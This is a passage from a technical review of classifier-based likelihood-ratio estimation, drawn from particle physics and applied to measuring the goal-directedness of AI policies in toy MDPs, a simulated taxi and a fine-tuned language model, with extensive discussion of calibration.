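The baseline process must also be able to produce every policy for which someone will want a ratio. UPS meets this requirement by design. URS does not meet it when used as the baseline for sparsity, which is why Stay had an infinite ratio there. The ATLAS Collaboration, which runs a large detector at the Large Hadron Collider, avoids this problem in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) by combining all the signal processes into one reference, so that the denominator is positive wherever the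 signal could appear. If neither process can produce an observation, the loss does not constrain its score. Hermans and colleagues illustrate this with three classifiers that are all optimal but disagree completely outside the region covered by the training data.

Finally, the classifier's input must contain everything on which the ratio depends. Suppose the training set mixes two versions of the two-room world. In one, action 1 leads to Left and action 2 to Right, and in the other they are swapped. A policy that takes action 1 in Left and action 2 in Right is Stay in the first version and Switch in the second. If the classifier's input is only the list of actions, both get a ratio of 7/12, although the true ratios are 0 for Stay and 7/6 for Switch. That ratio is correct for the list of actions but not for the policy in either world. Including the transitions in the input fixes this, but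 Xu and Rivera warn that the right answer may depend on the structure of the MDP in ways that are hard to capture with standard classifiers.

### Recovering the ratio from an imperfect score

The formula $s/(1-s)$ requires the score to equal $s^*$. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2016), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, show that much less is enough. Suppose that the score is a strictly monotonic function of the true ratio, so that a higher ratio always means a higher score, or always a lower one. The score may still be far from $s^*$. Their theorem states that

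$$\frac{p_1(\pi)}{p_0(\pi)} = \frac{P_1(u)}{P_0(u)}, \quad\text{where } u = s(\pi),$$

and where $P_1(u)$ and $P_0(u)$ are the probabilities that a policy from the goal process and one from the baseline process receive the score $u$. Replacing a whole policy with a single number therefore loses no information about which process produced it.

The proof is short when there are finitely many policies. All policies with the score $u$ have the same ratio, which we can call $r$. For each of them, $p_1(\pi) = r\,p_0(\pi)$, and so

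$$P_1(u) = \sum_{s(\pi)=u} p_1(\pi) = r\sum_{s(\pi)=u} p_0(\pi) = r\,P_0(u).$$

Dividing by $P_0(u)$ leaves $r$. Cranmer and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous data, where the sum becomes an integral over the surface on which the score equals $u$. The integral contains an extra factor for how steeply the score changes there, which cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

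In practice, this adds a second step, which is a form of calibration. After training, researchers generate fresh policies from both processes, run them through the classifier and make one histogram of scores for each process. The learned ratio for a new policy is the height of the first histogram at its score divided by the height of the second. Estimating two distributions of a single number is far easier than estimating distributions over millions of policies. There are also other ways to do this calibration.

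This step can recover the correct ratios even from the logistic regression above, which gives Switch a score of 0.67, the two policies that settle in one room 0.47, and Stay 0.28. URS produces the score 0.47 with probability 34/48 and UPS with probability 24/48, so the histograms give the correct ratio, 17/12. They also give the correct ratios for Switch (14/12) and Stay (0). The scores are in the wrong order, so this case goes slightly beyond the theorem as stated, but the proof needs only that policies with the same score have the same ratio.

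Cranmer and colleagues expect this approach to be more robust than using $s/(1-s)$ directly. They tested it on mixtures of normal distributions with a known ratio, using both a neural network and a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. The histograms brought both estimates closer to the true ratio. The random forest still left some artefacts because its score changes in steps, so observations with different ratios can get the same score.

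If the classifier does lump such observations together, no histogram can separate them. Cranmer and colleagues, crediting the statistician Radford Neal, argue that the result then has less power (the ability to tell two hypotheses apart) but remains valid (the stated strength of the evidence is correct). Suppose that a classifier's only input is the action in Left. The histograms give a ratio of 31/24 for policies that move and 17/24, or about 0.71, for policies that stay. Both ratios are valid. In a balanced collection, for example, 31 out of every 55 policies that move from Left come from URS. But Always left stays there, so it now gets 0.71 instead of 1.42, which turns evidence for a goal into evidence against one. Even with perfect calibration, a reader would be misled if they took 0.71 to be the ratio for the whole policy rather than for its action in one room.

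### How particle physics came to use learned ratios

Physicists could not compute the probability of a collision, so for decades they usually reduced each collision to one or two well-chosen numbers, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed (Brehmer and Cranmer, 2020, *Simulation-based inference methods for particle physics*). They then estimated the likelihoods from histograms of these numbers in simulated collisions. This quickly becomes impossible with more variables. Ten variables with ten bins each make ten billion bins, and the simulator would have to fill all of them. But keeping only one or two variables almost always throws away information.

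A trained classifier gave physicists a better number to put in the histogram. According to Cranmer and colleagues, by 2016 physicists had trained classifiers to separate a signal from the background in hundreds of searches at the Large Hadron Collider. They typically treated the score as one more measured variable and simulated its distribution, which is the two-step procedure of the theorem. This also suited physicists' caution about machine learning, because a poor classifier would reduce sensitivity without producing a false result.

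A single score is enough to compare two fixed hypotheses, but it may not be enough to measure a quantity that changes the shape of the distributions. The ATLAS Collaboration gives the example of a type of Higgs boson production in which signal and background interfere. The variable that best separates the hypotheses at one signal strength is not the best at another, so a histogram of any one variable loses some information. ATLAS therefore estimated the likelihood ratio for each collision as $s/(1-s)$, where $s$ is the classifier's score.

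Without the histogram, errors in the ratio can bias the measurement instead of just making it less sensitive, so the collaboration acknowledges that good estimates are essential. It considered calibrating the scores but found accurate, continuous calibration technically difficult. Instead, it averaged the output of hundreds of networks, each trained on a different resampling of the simulated data. Training ensembles of 500 networks took about 4,000 hours of GPU time. The example had only two sources of systematic uncertainty, whereas a full analysis can have more than 100.

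Galli (2026), in *Status and Prospects of the HEP Statistical Inference Ecosystem*, reports that ATLAS and CMS, the collider's other large general-purpose experiment, have both published analyses that use learned ratios. The traditional procedure, however, still relies on histograms or explicit formulas.

### From two hypotheses to a range of parameter values

Measuring a quantity requires comparing many possible values, and training a separate classifier for every pair would be impractical. Cranmer and colleagues instead train a single classifier that takes the parameter value $\theta$ as an additional input. The training set contains observations $x$ simulated at many values of $\theta$, along with observations simulated at one fixed reference value. The trained classifier gives the likelihood ratio between any $\theta$ and the reference, and dividing two of these ratios gives the likelihood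 ratio between any two values of $\theta$.

Hermans and colleagues found that the choice of reference, although arbitrary in theory, strongly affected the results. Ratios were unreliable for observations that neither the tested value nor the reference was likely to produce. Their solution is the standard form of what is now called neural ratio estimation. One class consists of matched pairs, each with a parameter value and an observation simulated from it. The other consists of mismatched pairs, in which the observation was simulated from a different, randomly drawn value. By the same derivation as before, the best classifier satisfies

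$$\frac{s^*(x,\theta)}{1-s^*(x,\theta)} = \frac{p(x,\theta)}{p(x)\,p(\theta)} = \frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)}.$$

The denominator averages over all parameter values, so it is positive for any observation the simulator can produce. Multiplying the ratio by the prior probability of $\theta$ gives the posterior.

For policies, $\theta$ could be the reward function. If every arrival in Right is rewarded, Always right is optimal with probability 1, while URS produces that policy with probability 17/48. The ratio is 48/17, about 2.8, so this reward function explains the policy better than a random one does. This again answers the question of which goal a system has, if it has one.

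$G$ does not need the reward function as an input because the frequencies of policies in the training set already reflect the average over all reward functions. An ordinary two-class classifier therefore learns the Bayes factor.

Physicists more often use the best-fitting value of an unknown parameter than an average over its values. With the best-fitting value, the ratio alone could not measure goal-directedness. Every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some reward function, so its best-fitting reward function gives it probability 1. In the two-room world, all four policies, including Stay, would have a ratio of 4.

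### Many collisions, one policy

Much of this applies unchanged to policies, because the derivation and the theorem hold for any kind of data. The main difference is how much data supports each conclusion.

Collisions are independent of one another to an excellent approximation, as Nachman and Thaler (2021), in *E Pluribus Unum Ex Machina*, explain. The likelihood ratio for a whole dataset is therefore the product of the ratios for the individual collisions:

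$$\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_N\mid\theta_A)}{p(x_1,\dots,x_N\mid\theta_B)} = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i\mid\theta_A)}{p(x_i\mid\theta_B)}.$$

Weak evidence accumulates quickly this way. A hundred collisions with a ratio of 1.1 each give a combined ratio of almost 14,000, so an experiment can make up for lost power by collecting more data. But errors accumulate too, and if every ratio is 1% too high, the product over a thousand collisions is about 21,000 times too high.

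A test often covers only one policy, which counts as a single observation. A 1% error in its likelihood ratio hardly matters. But when the ratio provides only weak evidence, such as the 17/12 for the policy Always left, examining the same policy again can't strengthen it.

Testing several policies from the same source would give stronger evidence, though about the procedure that generated them rather than about any one policy. A policy drawn from URS multiplies the ratio by about 1.34 on average (the geometric mean), so 16 independent draws would typically bring it to around 100. If a developer trains 16 systems on the same reward function, they are not 16 independent draws from URS, which picks a new reward function each time.

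The same problem arises when an evaluator watches one system in many situations, because all of its actions depend on a single reward function. In the two-room world, staying in Left has a ratio of 17/24 and moving from Right has a ratio of 31/24. Their product is 0.91, but the policy that does both, Always left, has a true ratio of 1.42. The product is wrong because the two actions are independent under UPS but not under URS. Repeated observations make the error larger. If a deterministic policy moves from Left ten times, the last nine observations add no information, yet multiplying the ratios would turn 1.29 into 13.

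*Hierarchical Neural Simulation-Based Inference Over Event Ensembles* (Heinrich, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of data, in which some unknowns affect the whole dataset and others affect only a single event. It shows that if an analysis averages over a shared unknown separately for each event, the results cannot in general be combined correctly afterwards. The paper's networks therefore take the whole set of events as input. One network encodes each event, and another works from the sum of the encodings, so the number of events can vary. A classifier that receives a complete policy already has all the actions together. If only recordings of behaviour are available, the classifier would need to receive all of a system's recordings as one example, and hundreds of recordings would still count as a single policy.

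## Experiments with classifiers trained on policies

Xu and Rivera tried the method on small random MDPs, a simulated taxi and a language model. In the small MDPs, they could solve for optimal policies exactly. For the taxi, they trained policies by trial and error, and for the language model, they replaced policies and rewards with activations and loss functions. They presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop and describe it as quite preliminary.

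### Ten thousand small worlds

Xu, Ngo and Soto had already reported the small-MDP experiment in March 2024, in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*. They generated 10,000 MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leads back to the same state. For half of the MDPs, they drew rewards by USS and solved for the optimal policy. For the other half, they drew a policy by UPS.

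Each MDP contributed one policy out of more than a million possible ones, so a classifier could not learn a policy's probability by seeing it again and again. It had to find properties that separate optimised policies from random ones across many different worlds. The researchers tried three kinds of input:

- **The full description.** This is the policy, the discount factor and the table of transitions, which for ten states and four actions has 400 entries.
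- **Loops.** A deterministic policy in a deterministic world must sooner or later return to a state it has visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. For each starting state, these features give the number of steps before the cycle begins and the length of the cycle.
- **Options.** These features record which states the policy stays in forever, and how many "out-arrows" it meets, meaning the states that can be reached in one step from the places it visits.

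They gave these inputs to a logistic regression and to a neural network with three layers of 64 units. Self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and the neural network was not significantly better than logistic regression. The results were roughly the same when URS replaced USS as the goal process, but the classifiers failed to separate USS from URS.

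Self-loops are so informative because random policies usually have more of them than optimal policies do. Suppose that exactly one action in each state is a self-loop. A random policy takes that action in 2.5 out of ten states on average. If every state can be reached from every other, an optimal policy with a discount factor close to 1 travels to the best cycle and stays there, so it has at most one self-loop. Only 24% of random policies have so few. Labelling every policy with at most one self-loop "optimised" and the rest "random" would therefore be right about 88% of the time. If the classifier's only input were whether a policy has at most one self-loop, the correct likelihood ratio would be about 4 for policies that do and 0 for those that don't. With a discount factor of 0.9, distant rewards count for less, so optimal policies settle into nearby self-loops more often and the rule would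 do worse.

The classifiers gave higher ratings to policies that met more out-arrows and took fewer self-loops. Xu and Rivera see this as a sign that their measure is connected to power-seeking, because Turner and colleagues had proved that optimal policies for most reward functions tend to keep options open. But the result was almost inevitable, since a classifier trained to recognise optimal policies should learn to use their known features. It confirms that the training worked and that the theorem's prediction holds in these worlds, but adds little evidence that a high rating indicates a dangerous system.

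The guaranteed self-loops also mattered. Xu and Rivera generated less structured MDPs, in which each action led to every state with some random probability, and drew 10,000 reward functions for them. The resulting optimal policies looked roughly uniformly distributed, and the most common policy appeared between one and three times. They found a similar but slightly weaker pattern in random deterministic MDPs. If optimising a random reward produced all policies equally often, $G$ would be 1 for every policy and a classifier would have nothing to learn.

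However, the number of times the most common policy appears is a weak test of this. Suppose these worlds also had ten states and four actions, which allow 1,048,576 policies. If all policies were equally likely, the most common one would usually appear twice in 10,000 draws. If URS produced only a tenth of the policies, so that those had a ratio of 10 and all others a ratio of 0, the most common one would usually appear three times. Both cases fit the reported range. Counting matching pairs would distinguish these cases much better, since we would expect about 48 pairs in the first case and about 480 in the second.

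### Policies for a simulated taxi

Taxi-v3 is a standard environment for practicing reinforcement learning. A taxi drives around a grid of 25 squares, picks up a passenger at one of four places and drops the passenger off at another. There are 500 states, each defined by the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. The taxi has six actions: four moves, picking up and dropping off. There are therefore $6^{500}$, or about $10^{389}$, deterministic policies.

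Xu and Rivera trained policies by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state and corrects them as the system acts. They made 50 tables with rewards from URS and 50 with rewards from USS. In this experiment, USS gave only five of the 500 states a reward that mattered. They trained each table for 10,000 episodes, or runs from start to finish. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

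They chose Q-learning because they considered exact solutions intractable in this environment. This is surprising because standard solvers can handle 500 states and six actions in seconds. Exact solutions would have kept the experiment closer to the definition of $G$, since a learned policy also depends on how its training went. A better reason to use Q-learning is that it provides practice for harder environments, where nobody can compute the optimum.

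The classifiers were small graph neural networks, which treat states as points joined by transitions and combine the information about each state with that of its neighbours. Xu and Rivera trained many of them and kept those with a loss below 0.6 on held-out policies for their ensemble. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 0.55 (the geometric mean), which is only slightly better than guessing. This threshold may still be reasonable, because even the best possible classifier for the two-room world has about the same loss. But nobody knows the best possible loss for the taxi, so we can't tell from the threshold how close these classifiers came to the true ratio.

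The ensemble then rated three sets of policies that neither URS nor USS had produced:

- ordinary Taxi policies, trained by Q-learning on the game's own rewards
- policies from Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many possible sequences of actions before choosing one, with the ordinary policies' tables as a guide
- ordinary policies altered to stay put less often, by giving each state in which the taxi stayed where it was a 50% chance of switching to an action that moves it

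The classifiers rated the ordinary policies as strongly URS and tree search as somewhat less so. The researchers were surprised that the altered policies were rated even more strongly URS. A URS rating indicates high goal-directedness when URS is compared with UPS, and low sparsity when URS is compared with USS.

The low sparsity is odd, because Taxi's own rewards are fairly sparse. The game gives 20 points for a delivery and takes away 10 for an illegal pickup or drop-off attempt and 1 for any other step. Xu and Rivera suggest that the difference arises because a delivery ends the episode, so a taxi can earn the 20 points only once, while a policy trained on randomly placed rewards can keep collecting them until time runs out. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the ratings, and they themselves call the tests inconclusive. The order of the ratings also depended on the classifiers.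 Among those that compared URS with UPS, the ones with a higher loss tended to rate tree search below the policies it was based on.

The high rating against UPS is also hard to interpret. To avoid numerical problems, Xu and Rivera used ordinary policies trained for only ten episodes in this comparison. An episode in Taxi lasts at most 200 steps, so each policy was trained on at most 2,000 steps, spread over a table with 3,000 entries. It could not have learned much about driving a taxi, so skill at the task is probably not what made it look so different from a random policy.

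### Two versions of the taxi experiment

An earlier version of the taxi experiment, from April 2024, had more encouraging results, and several of them contradict the later ones.

| | April 2024 | Xu and Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | only in states that end the episode | in 1% of all states |
| URS rewards | one for each transition | one for each state |
| Training for each policy | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
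| Loss of the classifiers used | below 0.2 | below 0.6 |
| Ordinary Taxi policies | looked sparse | did not look sparse |
| Scrambled policies | lower rating | about the same rating |
| Longer training | rating fell after 10,000 episodes | rating stayed near zero |

The scrambled policies tested whether the classifiers respond to contradictions. The idea comes from a discussion under the post by Xu, Ngo and Soto, where one commenter proposed that a policy with long-term goals should fit a value function with no immediate rewards, so that the value of each state is the value of the best state it leads to. Switch, in the two-room world, can't satisfy this condition. A reply suggested a related design that gives rewards only to terminal states, where the episode ends, and the April version used such rewards for its goal process.

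To create contradictions, Xu and Rivera took ordinary Taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. In April the ratings fell, as they should, but in the later version they hardly moved. Xu and Rivera then replaced every action in the policies with its opposite, swapping north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. A policy that stayed in place still did so, but every journey now went the wrong way. The ratings did not change. They conclude that their classifiers were responding to something other than this kind of coherence, such as how often a policy stays in place, and they count the result as evidence against proper generalisation.

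They also questioned the standard itself. If a Q-table describes a system with purely long-term goals, each entry should nearly equal the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so the gap

$$\left|\,Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right|$$

should be close to zero. They measured it every 400 episodes while a Taxi policy trained on the game's own rewards, and the gap grew. They take this to show that the absence of immediate rewards is a very strong assumption. The growth has a simpler cause, though. Q-learning moves each entry towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the gap should approach the size of the immediate reward, which is 1 for a normal step and 10 for an illegal one. In a table that starts with zeros, as is usual, the gap begins at zero and has to grow as the estimates improve. It would grow in the same way for a perfectly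 coherent taxi driver, so this check does not excuse the classifiers' failure on the scrambled policies.

The two versions also differ on the effect of training time. In April, the ordinary policies looked more and more like the products of sparse rewards until about 10,000 episodes, after which their ratings declined. That suggested that a classifier might be reliable only for policies with about as much training as its own examples, so applying it to large models would take a lot of compute. In the later version, the ratings stayed near zero for anything beyond a trivial amount of training. One batch of test policies had a median of about 200 episodes and another about 20,000. Xu and Rivera read this as good news, because it would allow briefly trained policies to stand in for ones trained much longer. But a classifier that gave a score near zero to every unfamiliar policy would produce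 the same result. A score that is already near zero also has little room to fall when someone scrambles the policy.

A classifier with a loss of 0.6 gives probabilities well away from 0 and 1 for most policies from the two processes it was trained to distinguish. If it then gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 for policies from neither process, it is probably extrapolating, so those probabilities are suspect.

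The change in the sparse rewards is a good candidate explanation for the reversal. April's goal process placed all rewards in terminal states, which resembled the taxi's real task, since delivering a passenger ends the episode. A process that scatters rewards over ordinary states favours policies that go to a good state and stay around it, which an ordinary taxi does not do. This would explain why the ordinary policies looked sparse in April but not later. It would also mean that the rating depends as much on how similar the game is to the goal process as on the policy.

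Training time could explain the decline after 10,000 episodes. By that point, the test policies in April had ten times as much training as any policy in the classifiers' training data, whereas the later classifiers were trained on policies with 10,000 episodes each. The stricter April classifiers may also have detected differences that the later ones did not, although only about one training run in eight reached a good result. The later version also added tree-search policies to the training data as a precaution against a confounder. Because all of these changed together, it is unclear from the two sets of results which mattered. Changing one at a time would separate their effects, and Xu and Rivera report that the full set of taxi experiments takes only about three hours on a laptop.

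### Language models trained on fewer tokens

Nobody can list a language model's states or write its policy as a table, so Xu and Rivera looked for an analogy to sparse and dense rewards in how the model learns. Their dense loss was the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which averages the model's errors in predicting each token (a word or part of a word) of a training text from the tokens before it. Their sparse loss counted the errors on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text.

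Xu and Rivera applied both to Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training texts came from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting models by their activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. To check whether the classifier generalised, they tested it on models fine-tuned on Orca Math, a different collection of maths problems.

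The classifiers rated the models in the expected order. One trained to separate one-token from all-token models gave new one-token models the highest sparsity rating, ten-token models a lower one and all-token models the lowest. Another, trained only on ten-token and all-token models, rated one-token models as sparser than anything in its training set. This second result is more impressive because the classifier had to extrapolate. Repeating the experiments with a different random seed made almost no difference.

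Xu and Rivera report a more modest accuracy of above 70% for detecting the dense loss on a new dataset, and it rose with the number of fine-tuning steps. They also tested a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the one that people prefer. The one-token classifier labelled it sparse with an accuracy of about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because this method makes only one update for each text, they regard the result as a tentative sign that the classifier works for a training method in real use. The comparison is loose because the preference loss depends on the probabilities of both full answers, so every token affects the update, whereas the one-token loss ignores errors on all tokens but one.

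The ratio from such a classifier also differs from $G$. Its two hypotheses are about which loss function was used in fine-tuning, and neither involves drawing a goal at random. The average error on a few random tokens is an unbiased estimate of the average error on all of them, so the sparse and dense losses push the model in the same direction on average, whereas the reward functions under USS and URS really differ. The sparse loss is noisier, so the classifier may have learned to recognise how noisy a model's fine-tuning was, which would produce the same ordering of one, ten and all tokens.

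Each classifier was also trained on activations from just two fine-tuned models, one for each class. The activations can supply thousands of examples, but they come from only one policy per process. The method as defined needs many policies from each process, because its numerator and denominator are probabilities over policies. Success on Orca Math shows that the difference between the two models recurs with other maths problems. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that they haven't shown the difference carries over to other types of model, and that their classifiers may be responding to general features of the fine-tuning procedure.

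### Accuracy, ordering and the size of the ratio

In all three settings, the researchers measured how often the classifiers assigned policies or models to the right class, or whether their ratings came out in a sensible order. They never compared a learned ratio with a known value of $G$. A classifier can do well on accuracy and ordering and still give the wrong ratios. For example, if it doubled the logarithm of every ratio, a policy with a true ratio of 4 would score 0.94, which corresponds to a ratio of 16, instead of 0.8. Every policy would stay on the same side of 0.5 and keep its place in the order, so neither accuracy nor ranking would reveal the error. The loss would rise, but an evaluator who didn't know the lowest possible loss could not tell why.

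Xu and Rivera also mention that there is no agreed ground truth for goal-directedness beyond toy examples, so they advise against putting much weight on any single test, whether it succeeds or fails. But $G$ has an exact definition, and in small enough worlds it is easy to check. An MDP with three states and three actions has 27 policies. If someone drew 100,000 reward functions and solved for the optimal policy each time, a typical policy would turn up about 3,700 times, enough to estimate its probability to within about 2%. Dividing that probability by 1/27 gives the ratio that a classifier should reproduce. This would separate the classifier's errors from faults in the definition, though it would not show that $G$ captures what people mean by a goal.

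### Other approaches since 2024

As of late 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. Later research on goal-directedness in language models has mostly returned to tasks with a known goal instead of comparing two random processes.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model performs a task with how well it could have performed if it had fully used its abilities. The tasks take place in Blocksworld, a simulated world where the model measures blocks and builds towers. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does the best it can. This addresses a weakness of $G$, which may give a low ratio to a clumsy system that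 is trying hard. However, the evaluator must choose the goal and measure the relevant abilities separately, and a score above 1 would mean the evaluator had misjudged those abilities.

Arghal and colleagues, who cite Xu and Rivera's work, also trained classifiers on a language model's activations, but with a different kind of label. As the model moved through its grid, they tried to decode its position, the marked square's position and the moves it planned to make. They recovered a rough map of the surroundings, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. The activations carried more information about the layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in writing about its next step, and more about the immediate move afterwards. The correct positions are known for every grid, so the researchers could check each decoded map against the real one.

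## Calibration of learned ratios

Accuracy and ranking don't show whether a learned ratio has the right size. Evaluators need to test calibration for that, which is the agreement between a classifier's scores and actual frequencies. In a collection with equal numbers of policies from the goal process (goal policies) and the baseline process (baseline policies), 80% of the policies that a calibrated classifier scores 0.8 are goal policies. That score gives a learned ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which matches the 4 to 1 ratio of goal policies to baseline policies in that group. In general, among policies with a learned ratio of $r$, the ratio of goal policies to baseline policies should be $r$ to 1.

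A classifier that gives every policy a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of the policies are goal policies. But all its likelihood ratios are 1, so it can't distinguish goal policies from the others.

### Errors near 0 and 1

A small error in a score of about 0.5 hardly affects the ratio. The same error near 1 can double it or worse.

| Correct score | Correct ratio | Ratio if the score is 0.005 too high |
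|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 199 |
| 0.994 | 166 | 999 |

A small error $\delta$ in the score $s$ changes the ratio by a proportion of about $\delta/(s(1-s))$. The denominator approaches zero as $s$ approaches 0 or 1, so the ratio is as sensitive to errors in scores near 0 as in scores near 1. Errors near 0 matter when someone uses a low ratio as evidence that a system has no goal.

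Finding such errors also takes many policies. Suppose a classifier gives 100 policies a score of 0.999. If the score is right, we should expect 0.1 baseline policies among them. If the right score is 0.99, we should expect one, but there is a 37% chance of finding none. An evaluator who finds no baseline policies among the 100 therefore can't tell a ratio of 999 from a ratio of 99.

### Tests that need only samples

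Evaluators can test calibration without knowing any true ratios. They need only fresh policies from both processes that played no part in training.

**The average.** If the baseline process can produce every policy that the goal process can, the correct ratio averages exactly 1 over baseline policies:

$$\sum_\pi p_0(\pi)\,\frac{p_1(\pi)}{p_0(\pi)} = \sum_\pi p_1(\pi) = 1.$$

In the two-room world, UPS produces each of the four policies equally often, so the average ratio is (17/12 + 17/12 + 14/12 + 0)/4 = 1, as expected. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* recommends this kind of check because it can reveal rounding problems in scores very close to 0 or 1.

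A bad classifier can pass this test by accident. The logistic regression whose only inputs are whether a policy stays in each room gets every ratio wrong, but its ratios of 0.89, 0.89, 2.01 and 0.39 average 1.04. An evaluator would need about 750 baseline policies for this excess over 1 to reach two standard errors. A perfect classifier can also fail the test if, for example, only one random policy in a billion resembles a goal policy. Nearly every sampled baseline policy then correctly gets a ratio close to 0, and the sample almost never includes the rare policies whose enormous ratios would bring the average up to 1.

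If the ratios are correct, at most 1 in $k$ baseline policies can have a ratio of $k$ or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1. For example, no more than 1% of baseline policies can have a ratio of 100 or more. If 5 out of 100 do, the classifier is almost certainly overconfident, since a correct one would produce that many at most 0.3% of the time. Likewise, at most 1 in $k$ goal policies can have a ratio of $1/k$ or less. This test can't detect underconfidence, so a classifier that always outputs 0.5 passes it.

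For a calibration curve, the evaluator groups policies by their learned ratio and counts how many in each group come from each process. For the logistic regression, the policies with a learned ratio of 2.01 are all copies of Switch, and goal policies outnumber baseline policies by only 14 to 12. Where the learned ratio is 0.89, goal policies outnumber baseline policies by 17 to 12. The curve shows the errors that nearly cancelled out in the average.

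Weighting each baseline policy by its ratio should give the baseline collection the same proportions of policies as the goal collection. For example, 12 copies each of Always left, Always right, Switch and Stay become 17, 17, 14 and 0, the proportions under URS. To test this in larger worlds, the evaluator trains a new classifier to distinguish the reweighted baseline policies from real goal policies. The ratios are wrong if this classifier does better than chance.

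Reweighting is a stricter test than the calibration curve. A classifier that is given only the action in Left can be perfectly calibrated, but reweighting with its ratios produces a collection that is 18% Stay, which URS never produces. A new classifier that is given both actions would distinguish the reweighted collection from URS samples.

Cranmer and colleagues tested reweighting on simulated data with five variables and a known ratio. The fresh classifier detected the faults both when the original classifier was well calibrated but poorly trained and when it was well trained but poorly calibrated. It could not separate the two sets when the exact ratios were used as weights. A weak classifier could also fail to do this, so they checked that the fresh classifier could separate the sets without the weights.

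They also tested whether changing the reference value in the denominator changed their results. The policy experiments allow a similar check, using three classifiers, one for each pair of UPS, URS and USS. The learned ratio of USS to URS multiplied by the learned ratio of URS to UPS should equal the learned ratio of USS to UPS. If these values differ for some policy, at least one of the classifiers is wrong about that policy.

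### Recalibration with histograms and isotonic regression

An evaluator can often correct a badly calibrated classifier's scores without retraining it. Besides the histograms described earlier, Cranmer and colleagues suggest isotonic regression, which assumes that the scores rank the policies correctly and changes only the values of the scores.

Isotonic regression sorts the policies by score and gives each goal policy a 1 and each baseline policy a 0. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. For six policies labelled 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it averages the third and fourth and returns new scores of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The formula $s/(1-s)$ then turns these scores into ratios of 0, 0, 1, 1, $\infty$, $\infty$.

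Unlike histograms, isotonic regression doesn't require anyone to choose the bins. But it assumes that the true ratio never falls as the classifier's score rises, which can be wrong. The logistic regression scores Switch above the two policies that settle in one room, although Switch's true ratio is lower. Isotonic regression therefore merges all three and gives them a ratio of 4/3, even with unlimited data, whereas histograms recover 17/12 for the two policies that settle and 14/12 for Switch.

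Recalibration also needs its own data. Xu and Rivera had 100 taxi policies, 50 from each process. Even if they had used all of them for recalibration and none for training, ten equally full bins would have held only ten policies each. A bin with five policies from each process gives an estimated ratio of 1, but the true ratio could easily be 1/3 or 3.

High ratios are even harder to calibrate. If all 50 goal policies fall into the top bin and none of 50 baseline policies do, the histograms give an infinite ratio. But even if the baseline process put 6% of its policies in that bin, a sample of 50 would have none there about one time in twenty, so the data support only a ratio above about 17. Supporting a ratio of 99 in the same way would take about 300 baseline policies, and a ratio of 999 would take about 3,000.

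Cranmer and colleagues saw the same kind of noise in their tests. Their estimated likelihood was rough mainly because each calibration used a finite sample, and partly because the bin edges shifted. Running more simulations would reduce the noise, and this is feasible for the taxi. All the taxi experiments together take about three hours on a laptop, so training a thousand policies should take little more than a day.

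### Overconfidence across seven methods

*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested the calibration of seven methods of simulation-based inference, including neural ratio estimation. The task in each of its seven problems was to infer a simulator's parameters from its output. The problems included an artificial one and simulations of epidemics, queues, particle collisions and colliding black holes.

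Each method returns a region that should contain the true parameter with a stated probability, such as 95%. The researchers measured coverage, which is how often the region actually contained the true parameter. They could do this because the simulator started from known parameters. If 95% regions contain the true parameter only 80% of the time, the method is overconfident.

The experiments used between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. For methods that learn to handle any observation at once, the researchers trained five networks for each amount of data and checked coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations. Other methods have to start again for every observation, so the researchers repeated the whole procedure for 300 observations. This took around 2,800 days of processor time for an average method, compared with 200 for one that needs no restart. Repeating the procedure for the two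 astronomy problems would have required too much computation.

Hermans and colleagues found that every method they tested was overconfident on at least one problem. They plotted actual coverage against stated levels from 5% to 95%, and each method had curves where actual coverage fell below the stated level. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small training sets, but large ones did not guarantee good coverage. Even their smallest training set was about ten times as large as the set of taxi policies.

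They consider overconfidence worse than excessive caution, because wrongly ruling out a true value can mislead later research. They also point out that a classifier test can't tell the two apart. In their example, a classifier distinguishes an approximation from the truth equally well whether the approximation is too narrow or too wide. The reweighting test has the same limitation, so it needs to be accompanied by a calibration curve.

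A more cautious learned estimate of a policy's likelihood ratio is closer to 1. Such an estimate isn't always safer, because a ratio near 1 may reassure an evaluator even when the policy is strongly goal-directed.

### What ensembles do for a single ratio

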